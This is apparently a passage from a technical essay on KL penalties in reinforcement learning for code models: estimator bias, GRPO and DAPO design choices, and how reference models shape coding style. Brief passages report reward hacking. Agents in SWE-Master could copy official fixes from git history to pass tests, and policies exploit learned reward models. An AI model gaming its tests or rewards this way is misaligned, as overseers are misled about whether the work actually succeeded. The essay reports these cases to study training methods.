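An estimator of the divergence should equal it on average over many samples. In the Fibonacci example, where the policy wrote each program half of the time, the divergence was 0.51 nats. If we treat each program as a single token, k1 is 1.61 for the cramped program and −0.59 for the tidy one, which averages to 0.51. The values of k3 are 0.81 and 0.21, which also average to 0.51, while k2 averages 0.73. k1 and k3 are unbiased estimators of the divergence, and k2 is biased. GRPO uses k3 because it is unbiased and never negative, and in this example it also varies less than k1.

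The variance of k3 is low only when the two models are similar. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding-agent model trained by reinforcement learning with a KL term. It notes that many open-source systems use k3, but Cursor uses k1 because the variance of k3 increases drastically as the models diverge. The report illustrates this with two bell curves that have the same width and different centers. If the divergence is $D$, k1 has a variance of $2D$ and k3 has a variance of $e^{2D} - 1 - 2D$. At 0.5 nats, k3 has a slightly lower variance than k1 (0.72 versus 1), but at 5 nats its variance is about 22,000, compared with 10 for k1.

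### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

An unbiased estimator gives the right average for the current policy. Training also needs to know how the divergence would change if the policy changed, and that is a different question. A small change to the policy alters the estimator's value for each token, and it alters how often the policy writes each token. For one token position, with $k$ standing for any of the estimators, the full gradient therefore has two terms:

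$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla \ln \pi]$$

Putting the estimator in the loss computes only the first term. A reward is a fixed number once the rollout exists, so putting the estimator there computes only the second term. Shah and colleagues show that the choice of estimator determines whether the missing term matters.

For k1, the first term is always zero. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \ln \pi$, and its average is

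$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The gradient of k1 in the loss does not depend on the reference model and averages to zero, so it adds noise to each update without, on average, keeping the policy near the reference. Putting k1 in the reward gives exactly the right gradient on average, because the only term it leaves out is this one that averages to zero. Cursor does not specify whether it puts k1 in the loss or the reward, which determines whether the penalty has any effect.

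For k3 in the loss, the gradient at a sampled token is $(1 - r)\nabla \ln \pi$. The 1 averages to zero as before, and what remains is

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence at that token. GRPO's formula contains an estimate of reverse KL, but its updates reduce something close to forward KL. The match isn't exact because the policy still generates the tokens before each position.

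Liu, Liu and colleagues proved in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025) that using k2 in the loss gives the same expected gradient as using k1 in the reward, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Their proof treats the whole response as a single action. Like GRPO, a system that applies k2 to each token separately leaves out the later drift that each token causes.

The versions can be compared on a simple example in which the policy chooses between two options, such as tidy and cramped code, and the choice depends on one adjustable score. The table shows how strongly each penalty pulls that score back toward the reference model when β is 1. A negative number means the penalty pushes the policy further away.

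| Probability of an option: policy / reference | k1 in reward or k2 in loss (exact) | k3 in loss (GRPO) | k1 in loss | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 / 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 / 0.000001 | 3.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.95 |

The second row shows the problem with using k3 in the reward. When the policy writes an option that has become rare, k3 subtracts 45.1 from the reward, so the policy learns to write that option even less often, although the reference model chooses it half of the time.

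The other two rows matter more for coding style. If the policy has picked up a habit that the reference model shows one time in a million, GRPO's pull against it is about seven times weaker than the exact gradient's. If the policy has almost stopped using a common convention, GRPO's pull to restore it is about ten times stronger. So on average GRPO penalizes strange code less than its formula suggests, and preserves variety better.

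In practice, the penalty does not reliably preserve variety, because nearly all of its pull toward the old convention comes from the one sample in a hundred where the policy still uses it. Once the convention stops appearing in rollouts, the penalty has no samples of it to reinforce.

### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The reference was the initial model in every run. They sampled five answers per problem and used the average reward of the other four as each answer's baseline, without dividing by the standard deviation. Omitting that division may be why k1 in the reward was stable here, while Yao and colleagues' runs collapsed when they subtracted the penalty before GRPO's normalization.

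With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at some settings, including β = 1. The other two versions, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably, and both models scored higher with smaller β.

Of the stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 were on average 6.21% higher in relative terms on two mathematics benchmarks and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). The exact gradient therefore helped both models, but only Qwen's results support the claim that it especially helps outside the training domain.

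In another test on Qwen, Shah and colleagues put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. Using k3 in both places also outperformed using it in the loss alone, as the theory predicts.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using about 7,300 mathematics problems and a large β of 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Liu and colleagues saw noise and Shah and colleagues sometimes saw instability, but the term did not work as a penalty in either study. Both k2 and k3 in the loss constrained the policy and lowered its reward. The policy stayed closer to the reference model with k2 than with k3, and its rewards and response lengths varied less.

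None of these runs involved code. The nearest test is Shah and colleagues' experiment on CodeIO, a task in which a model reads a piece of code and, without running it, predicts the output from given inputs or the inputs from the output. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 15,000 generated problems with β at 0.1. Training without any penalty did best, while k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward tended to hurt. The result has no direct bearing on style, because the task measures whether a model understands code and doesn't require it to write programs.

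The penalty was more useful when training was asynchronous, which means that one group of processors generates rollouts with a slightly outdated policy while another trains the current one. This is common in large training runs because long rollouts would otherwise leave processors idle. Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older rollouts. Training without a penalty was unstable. With β at only 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept it stable, but the other two versions did not. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10. These results suggest that a small KL penalty is worth keeping for stability, apart from any concern about style.

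### Correcting k3

Outdated rollouts cause another problem for GRPO. Clipping and the ratio $\rho_t$ adjust the advantage for the fact that $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ wrote the tokens, but the usual k3 term has no such adjustment. For its V3.2 model, whose training included programming and coding agents, DeepSeek (2025) multiplied the estimator by the same ratio:

$$\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)} - 1\right)$$

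At the first gradient step the ratio equals 1, so the correction might seem to change nothing. But the ratio depends on the policy's parameters, so it contributes to the gradient even then. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \pi + \pi \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

and the gradient of this is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\,\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla \ln \pi$$

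The corrected version replaces the factor $1 - r$ from ordinary k3 with the log-ratio, which the exact reverse-KL gradient uses for a single token. For a token with a probability of 0.01 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, ordinary k3 multiplies $\nabla \ln \pi$ by −49, while the corrected version multiplies it by −3.91 at the first step.

DeepSeek made the change because ordinary k3 gives such tokens disproportionately large, unbounded weights. The resulting updates are noisy, and their effects build up until the quality of later samples falls and training becomes unstable. The correction makes the gradient unbiased for the divergence at each token, but it still doesn't penalize a token for drift the token causes later in the program.

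The correction also changes which departures from the reference model the penalty resists most. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the corrected version should discourage code that the reference model would almost never write more strongly, but do less to restore conventions that the policy is abandoning.

### The same β can hold style with different force

Shah and colleagues took two measurements relevant to this trade-off, again on Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH. Compared with k3 in the loss, k1 in the reward gave better accuracy but a higher forward KL divergence from the reference model and lower entropy, which means the policy concentrated its choices on fewer options. They caution that these measurements don't explain the difference in accuracy. GRPO's biased penalty could be the better choice for preserving the range of styles in human code, but they did not test this on code.

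Advantage scaling also affects the relative strength of the penalty. GRPO divides the test reward by the group's standard deviation but leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation in terms of their balance. The effective β is half the stated value if 8 of 16 programs pass, and about a quarter if only one passes. A GRPO policy is therefore freer to depart from the reference model's style on hard problems, as long as at least one attempt succeeds.

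The scaling has a much larger effect when the reward includes a small preference about style. Suppose all 16 programs pass, and a length penalty leaves the four terse ones with 0.05 more reward than the others. The standard deviation is about 0.022, so the terse programs get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. These are the same advantages as when 4 of 16 programs pass and the others fail. On this problem, the reference model has about 46 times less influence than the stated β implies. Cursor stopped dividing by the standard deviation because it found that doing so greatly amplifies small differences in behavior when all rollouts are equally correct.

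Two code models trained on the same problems with β = 0.04 can therefore end up at very different distances from the reference model. The KL divergence from the reference, measured at the end of training, is a better guide than β to how far a policy has moved, though it doesn't show how much of the change was stylistic.

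## Whose coding style the reference model holds

A policy that stays close to its reference model stays close to human coding norms only if the reference model's code follows them. A team can use a checkpoint from before or after instruction tuning as the reference, or fine-tune a model on human solutions to the task.

### Before and after instruction tuning

A pretrained model has learned from professional libraries, student exercises and competition entries. It continues whatever text it receives, so the prompt determines how much each source influences its code. That code is probably the closest thing to a sample of human practice, including bad practice. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), training on preferences raised pretrained models' coding-style scores by 108% on average, which suggests that their style had much room for improvement.

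Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of requests and answers, and other language models generated much of the public data for it. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared seven pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. In one test, they removed single lines from 100 human-written Python classes, 2,557 lines in all, and counted how often each model restored the original line exactly. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder did so 84.2% of the time before tuning and 80.1% after. The pretrained version did better in all seven pairs, but the gap was under one percentage point and not statistically significant for the two larger DeepSeek-Coder models.

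Chang and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on public data. Its exact-match rate fell from 79.9% to 78.4% after 5% of the first dataset, and to 77.1% by the end of the second. A completion can fail to match because its style differs or because it is wrong, so some of the drop may come from errors. Tuned models also tended to add redundant code, which accounted for 48% of the tuned 7-billion-parameter model's failures in a sample from another fill-in test, compared with 10% of the pretrained model's.

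The pretrained model's coding style is closer to human style than the tuned model's, but only modestly so when both were trained on human code. The pretrained model is also awkward to use as the reference because it does not reliably answer requests. A policy that starts from the tuned model would already be far from it at the first step, and the KL penalty would discourage following instructions as well as changes of style.

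Pretraining data also contains a smaller share of human-written code than it used to. According to *CodeAlchemy* (2026), early code models trained mostly on raw GitHub files, while newer datasets add code that language models have rewritten. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used Qwen3 32B to rephrase all the raw Python in its code corpus, partly with prompts based on a style guide, and checked the results with Pylint. The 10.6-trillion-token corpus in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also includes synthetic rewriting and code review. The proportions vary, and natural data was still the majority in Qwen3-Coder-Next's continued pretraining. A reference model trained on rewritten files will favor an earlier model's version of tidy code, which may pass a linter without resembling what people write.

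The same worry applies to prose. Nobody can rule out that newer pretrained models such as Llama learned from other models' output, so *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares an older one, davinci-002, to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is uncontaminated by fallout.

### How far instruction-tuned models are from human code

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), the largest comparison, pairs 787,562 human functions from GitHub with versions that three instruction-tuned models wrote from each function's docstring, the short description at the top of a function. The models were DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20b for C). Most of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence that human and model code can differ than of how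 much they differ today.

| Human / average of the three models | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per function | 12.8 / 6.6 | 14.1 / 7.8 | 26.4 / 11.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4.0 / 2.5 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 6.0 / 3.3 |
| Distinct tokens in all functions | 70,542 / 62,060 | 57,356 / 50,325 | 60,120 / 51,388 |

The models wrote about half as much code as people, with fewer branches and a smaller vocabulary. Their functions also varied much less in length (a standard deviation of 5 lines in Python, against 15). GPT-3.5, which was given only the docstring, gave Python functions names averaging 17.6 characters, compared with 13.7 for people. Some of these differences come from the set-up, because the human authors knew the whole repository and their functions had often gained error handling and special cases that were missing from the docstrings.

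Improta and colleagues also trained n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it, separately on human and machine-written code. In Python, a model trained on human code needed 5.06 bits per token to predict other human code, while models trained on machine-written code needed about 6.46. The difference of 1.4 bits, or 0.97 nats, is a rough estimate of the KL divergence per token between human and machine-written code, averaged over the human code. Across the three languages, the same calculation gives between 0.8 and 1.8 nats. In Gorinski and colleagues' runs, the policy's divergence from its reference never exceeded 0.2 nats per token, even without a limit.

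The comparison is crude because the n-gram models ignore the prompt and assign very low probability to names that occur in only one repository. Improta and colleagues attribute most of the gap in predictability to the choice of names. Human code was the least predictable in every language only after they replaced names and literal values with placeholders. Before that, GPT-3.5's Python was harder to predict than human Python. Still, the estimate suggests that the choice of reference model may matter more for human style than how close the penalty keeps the policy to it.

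Clustering the authors by these distances separated human code from all the models' code in each language, so the models share a recognizable style. They also differ from each other, and *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found that models solving the same task have consistent preferences in structure, length and commenting that are strong enough to identify the model.

Commenting is one of the habits that vary most between models, although heavy commenting is often described as typical of AI assistants. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured comments in 88 models' solutions to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. Among the 16 models that solved at least 80% of the problems, comments made up from 0.1% of the output tokens (OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B) to 71.4% (an early Gemini 2.5 Pro). For nearly half of the 88 models, the share was above 20%. The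 paper did not compare the models with people, but in *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset for detecting AI-written code, the median human program had a single comment line.

Pan and colleagues also found that most models comment about as much on problems they solve as on problems they fail. A test reward therefore does little to change how much they comment, and the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the comment rate almost unchanged. A policy will tend to stay near its starting rate, whether that is 71% or 0.1%.

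*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements change. It compared code from 15 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose, measured by the share of lines that are duplicated or match wasteful patterns, and 2.0 times as eroded, meaning that more of its complexity sat in a few overgrown functions. This is consistent with the short functions in Improta and colleagues' data, since writing a single function from a docstring leaves little room for duplication. Some of the wasteful patterns come from observed agent code, so the measure may detect verbosity better in agents' code than in people's. The models are also finished products that have probably had much reinforcement learning, so their code shows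 what the next round of training might start from, not what SFT alone produces.

Human coding style is also changing, possibly toward that of the models. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers and found that the share of Python function names in snake_case, which language models favor, rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that Python function names averaged 16.0 characters in repositories with commits that mention language models and 13.7 in others. Neither result proves that the models caused the change, and some of the trends began before the models were common. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reports that the amount of code flagged as machine-written fell in most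 of the repositories it covers, but the detectors it relies on make many mistakes.

### The prompt selects the style

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference on the same prompt, so the relevant style is the one the reference has for that prompt. One model's style can vary a lot between prompts. Among the programs that passed their tests in Wakamatsu and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an average maintainability index of 82.6 on basic Python exercises and 66.9 on contest problems. Its average code smell score, where higher is better, was 1.0 out of 10 on the exercises and 3.6 on the contest problems. A small network could predict both scores from a model's internal activations before the model wrote any tokens, with average rank correlations of 0.65 for the maintainability index and 0.57 for the smell score across the models tested. Difficulty explains some of this, since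 harder problems need longer programs.

Examples in the prompt have a larger effect. Xu and colleagues asked six models to solve problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and compared the results with human solutions from before 2020. Given only the problem, the models wrote code with a cosine similarity of 0.21 to 0.32 to the human solution, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. When the prompt also included the human solution and asked for a revision, the similarity rose to between 0.50 and 0.85. Much of the increase must come from copying, which is also how a model picks up local conventions.

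Repositories supply such examples naturally. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned on Pharo, a little-used programming language, completed code from real projects. Measured by shared character sequences, its completions were 60.1% similar to the original human code without context and 76.0% similar when the prompt included recently modified methods. *Learning to Commit* (2026) attributes the rejection of many agents' pull requests to ignored project conventions, and improved an agent's results by having it first study the repository's earlier commits. A reference model given such context will assign more probability to the project's own style, and the penalty will discourage departures from that style.

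Instructions in the prompt can also change the reference model's style. Pan and colleagues found that models write more or fewer comments when asked. In *SlopCodeBench*, prompts that asked for quality reduced initial verbosity by up to 35%, though the code then deteriorated as fast as it did without them. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model's cleaner style if the training prompts include such instructions, and close to its default style if they don't.

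The KL penalty is computed only on training prompts. Suppose a team trains on contest problems, and the policy develops a general preference for one-letter variable names. The reference may also use one-letter names on those prompts, so the penalty barely increases. Such names would look out of place in a company's codebase, but no training prompt comes from there. The policy may still match the reference on repository work, because it started as a copy, but the penalty does not measure whether it does. A team could extend the penalty to repository work by adding repository prompts to each batch. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term from the reward, so computing it on these prompts requires rollouts but no tests.

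### A good reference and a bad one

The hypothesis is most likely to hold when the reference has been fine-tuned on good human solutions to the same kind of task that the policy will train on. If the fine-tuning succeeds completely, the reference's distribution matches the human one. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small β, the optimal policy then samples from this distribution, restricted to the programs that pass. CompCoder used a reference of roughly this kind but did not isolate the effect of the penalty.

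Xu and colleagues found that human contest solutions scored lower on maintainability than those of nearly all the models they compared, and lowest of all in C and C++. A reference model fine-tuned on these human solutions would reflect human norms for contests but would be a poor guide for software that someone has to maintain.

Now take a reference that is already far from human code. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far a policy can get from it. If the policy is $D$ nats from the reference on some prompt, then for any set of programs $S$, such as the heavily commented ones,

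$$\left|\pi(S) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)\right| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

Suppose that people comment heavily in 20% of programs. If the reference model does too, a policy whose KL divergence from it is at most 0.02 nats must comment heavily in 10% to 30% of programs. But if the reference comments heavily in 80% of programs, the same limit keeps the policy at 70% or more. Tightening the limit to 0.005 nats raises that minimum to 75%, so a stronger penalty keeps the policy further from human practice. Matching the human rate would require a divergence of at least 0.83 nats, which at β = 0.1 means a penalty of at least 0.083, and the tests would give no extra reward to offset it.

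The inequality is usually too weak to guarantee anything about whole programs. At 2 nats it allows a share to change from 0% to 100%, and Gorinski and colleagues' main target allows far more than 2 nats for a program of ordinary length. The policy can then lose the reference model's habits, whether the reference is good or bad, if something else in training discourages them.

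## Why reasoning recipes weakened or dropped the penalty

Since 2025, many teams have lowered β, updated the reference model toward the policy during training, or removed the KL penalty altogether. These changes reduce or eliminate the penalty's ability to preserve the reference model's behavior. Most of these teams were training models that reason at length before answering. Much of their evidence comes from mathematics, and not all of their reasons apply to code.

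### A small β and a reference that moves

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained with GRPO on mathematics, programming contests and logic. One of them, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning because DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, a fortieth of the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. At that value, a full reward of 1 offsets the KL penalty for 1,000 nats of drift from the reference model, instead of 25.

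DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, similar to the iterative variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the reference changed 25 times before training ended.

The closed-form optimum shows what this does in the ideal case. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each replacement. The first round multiplies each program's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, the next round multiplies the result by the same factor, and after $n$ rounds

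$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for the original reference with β divided by $n$. In the earlier example, a length penalty leaves terse programs with 0.05 more reward than clean ones. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 then produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.01, with about 98% of passing programs terse.

If training reached the optimum, programs with equal rewards would keep their original odds however often the reference moved. Real training doesn't reach it, and a moving reference makes the resulting errors permanent. In the softmax example, the odds of clean to terse code drifted from 3 to 1 to about 65 to 1, although the reward favored neither. A fixed reference would keep pulling the odds back toward 3 to 1, however weakly. Once a team copies the drifted policy into the reference, the penalty pulls the odds toward 65 to 1 instead.

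R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek addressed this in its second model, R1, without strengthening the KL penalty. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. It also added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. It left β at 0.001 and set the clip ratio ε to 10, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping took effect. This evidence concerns the reasoning text rather than the code, and DeepSeek reports no run with a larger β, which might have prevented the mixing.

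Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move the reference gradually. Their reference is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters θ:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

The best results with a moving-average reference came from η = 0.99 and an update every ten steps. After 1,000 steps, the original parameters still have a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in the average. DeepSeek's schedule would have replaced the reference twice by then, so the starting model influences the reference for much longer under the moving average.

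Zhang and Ba also work out how such a reference affects the policy when the push from the reward stays roughly constant. With a fixed reference, the policy moves away until the pull of the penalty balances the push, and then it stops. With a moving average, the gap between the two models settles at a constant size, but both keep moving. Their equations give the policy's speed as a fraction of its speed without a penalty:

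$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

Here α is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to parameter changes in that direction. If αβλ equals 1 − η, the policy moves at half speed. A moving reference therefore only slows the policy, whereas a fixed one limits how far it can go. This difference is large for coding style, because even a slow change can take the style arbitrarily far from where it started if it continues long enough.

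With the moving average, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for ordinary GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model answering questions with a search engine, the moving average alone raised the average score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Zhang and Ba did not train on code or measure style.

### DAPO removes the term

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is a variant of GRPO that many later recipes copy. Its developers trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They removed the KL penalty and made several other changes:

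- They raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster.
- They discarded problems on which all 16 rollouts succeeded or all failed, and sampled others until the batch was full.
- They gave every token in a batch the same weight. GRPO gives every rollout the same weight, which had let gibberish and repetition in very long outputs go almost unpunished.
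- They subtracted reward from outputs longer than 16,384 tokens.

Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50%. The developers report the score after each of several additions, but no step isolates the effect of removing the KL penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a model can train well without the penalty, but not whether keeping it would have hurt performance.

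When every rollout for a problem passes, only the KL penalty still acts on the policy, so the policy could recover the reference model's stylistic conventions on that problem without competing pressure from the tests. DAPO drops these uniform groups from the batch, so adding a KL term back would not restore that effect.

Other teams borrowed from DAPO. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long reasoning, adopts its filtering of uniform groups, equal weighting of tokens and removal of the KL term. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO for all the reinforcement learning stages of a system that writes, tests and repairs contest programs. The paper lists two advantages of DAPO, neither related to the KL penalty. DAPO has no value model, and its looser upper clipping limit allows a large update when the model finds a rare bug fix that passes every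 test. In this case the penalty seems to have disappeared from code training because a popular algorithm for mathematics lacked it.

### Do the reasons hold for code?

DAPO calls the KL penalty unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can diverge significantly from the initial model. This argument is weak as it stands, because if training would move the policy far from the initial model, the penalty will have a large effect, but that doesn't show whether the effect is harmful.

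The minimum divergence needed for correct answers is also small. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the closest policy that always solves it is the reference distribution restricted to correct outputs. Its KL divergence from the reference is $\ln(1/p)$ nats. For a problem that the reference solves once in a thousand attempts, this is 6.9 nats, however long the outputs are. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.28, well below the reward of 1. Real policies diverge much more, because a model can't filter its outputs for correctness before generating them, so training has to change how it reasons in general.

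Length makes this worse if the training system adds up the penalty over the whole output, as PPO does. If the policy drifts by 0.07 nats per token, the limit that Gorinski and colleagues used, a 200-token function is 14 nats from the reference and a 20,000-token reasoning process is 1,400 nats from it. At β = 0.04, the penalties are 0.56 and 56, and the second far exceeds a test reward of 1. GRPO avoids the problem by penalizing each token for its own drift and averaging the penalties.

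Zhang and Ba recommend this token-level penalty for long reasoning. On their search questions, WARP, an older method that penalizes the sequence as a whole, scored 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO, although the two methods also differ in other ways. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, penalizing tokens for later drift helped a larger model but hurt a smaller one.

For code, the argument for weakening or dropping the penalty applies to only part of the output. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then a short program, and the reasoning is the part that has to change. A team could compute the penalty only on the program's tokens, which is easy in GRPO because it has a separate penalty for every token. The reference model would take the policy's reasoning as context, so the penalty would compare how the two models write the program after the reasoning has settled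 on a method. None of the reports on these recipes mentions trying this.

Another argument for dropping the penalty is that it was meant for learned reward models, whereas a rule that checks the final answer works equally well on unfamiliar outputs. DAPO and *DeepSeek-R1* avoid learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies tend to exploit them. DeepSeek did use learned rewards for general requests in R1's final stage, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead the policy to exploit them.

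This argument is convincing for mathematics problems with integer answers, but much less so for code, because tests are incomplete. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to fix bugs in real repositories and had to block `git log` and `git show`, because an agent could have used them to copy the official solution from the project's history and pass every test. Even a perfect test suite would not score style.

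The reference model also takes up memory. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 20-billion-parameter model on questions from Indian entrance examinations in science and mathematics. The team dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference together did not fit on their two H100 processors. At 16 bits per parameter, a second copy of the model would take about 42 gigabytes. This reason applies equally to code, but a hardware limit is not evidence that the penalty is useless.

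Using a reference model does not always require keeping a second copy in memory. Rastogi and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the original model and adds small trainable matrices, here 0.15% of all parameters. The frozen model could have served as the reference, since switching off the added matrices gives the reference probabilities with extra computation but no second copy. Large laboratories have other options. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training system that holds more than ten teacher models in shared storage and loads each one when a batch needs it. For a company that can do this, one reference model is a modest addition.

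The last common reason is that keeping the policy close to the reference model slows exploration. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, removes the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". With a reward of 1 for success, the optimal policy's odds of solving a problem are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, then at β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the optimal policy still fails about 98% of the time. At β = 0.04 the factor is 7 × 10¹⁰, and the optimal policy almost always succeeds. At β = 0.001 the penalty has practically no effect on whether the optimal policy solves the problem.

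A strong penalty can keep a policy from learning rare solutions. The values in DeepSeek's recipes would not prevent this learning, though they may well slow it. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, models scored higher with smaller β. Faster training is valuable to a team paying for the computation, but a team that cares about style has to weigh that speed against the code the trained policy writes.

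### Software engineering agents

Song and colleagues applied the practice to software engineering, where an agent explores a repository, edits files and runs tests until it submits a patch. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful attempts by two other models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. They then trained it with a variant of GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a patch that passed both the tests that reproduce the bug and the tests that check that existing behavior still works. When an agent ran out of time or steps, its unfinished patch was submitted automatically and earned half the reward if it passed.

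Song and colleagues removed the KL penalty so that the policy could move away from the SFT model and "optimize more aggressively towards the verifiable reward signal". Reinforcement learning raised the share of issues that the agent resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, from 57.8% to 61.4%, and from 27.6% to 33.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model. There was no comparison run that kept the penalty, so we can't attribute the gain to removing it. They also didn't measure how the style of the patches changed.

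Dropping the penalty is most worrying for style here, because tests alone determine the score of a patch that a developer would have to read and maintain. But the discarded reference had just been trained on patches by MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, so a penalty would have preserved some of their coding style along with that of human developers.

Cursor kept a KL term when it trained Composer 2 on similar work. Its method otherwise draws heavily on Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes normalization terms that bias the updates. The main text of the Composer 2 report does not give the KL coefficient β or the reference model. Cursor reports that both the average score and the best score among several attempts improved during training. This suggests that the policy did not narrow to a few solutions, but the KL term may not be the cause.

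The KL term did not prevent strange habits. Cursor noticed that the model would start leaving long chains of thought in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor responded by adding rewards for behavior to its existing rewards for coding style and communication.

A KL penalty may be poorly suited to stopping the habit with comments, because most of the surprise comes at the start. Suppose the reference model opens a rambling comment in 1% of programs and the policy does so in 50%. Once the comment is open, both models continue it in much the same way, so the rest adds almost nothing to the divergence. The total is

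$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.61 \text{ nats},$$

whether the comment runs to ten tokens or a thousand. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.0016. A reviewer would find the thousand-token comment far more annoying, but the KL penalty barely distinguishes between them.

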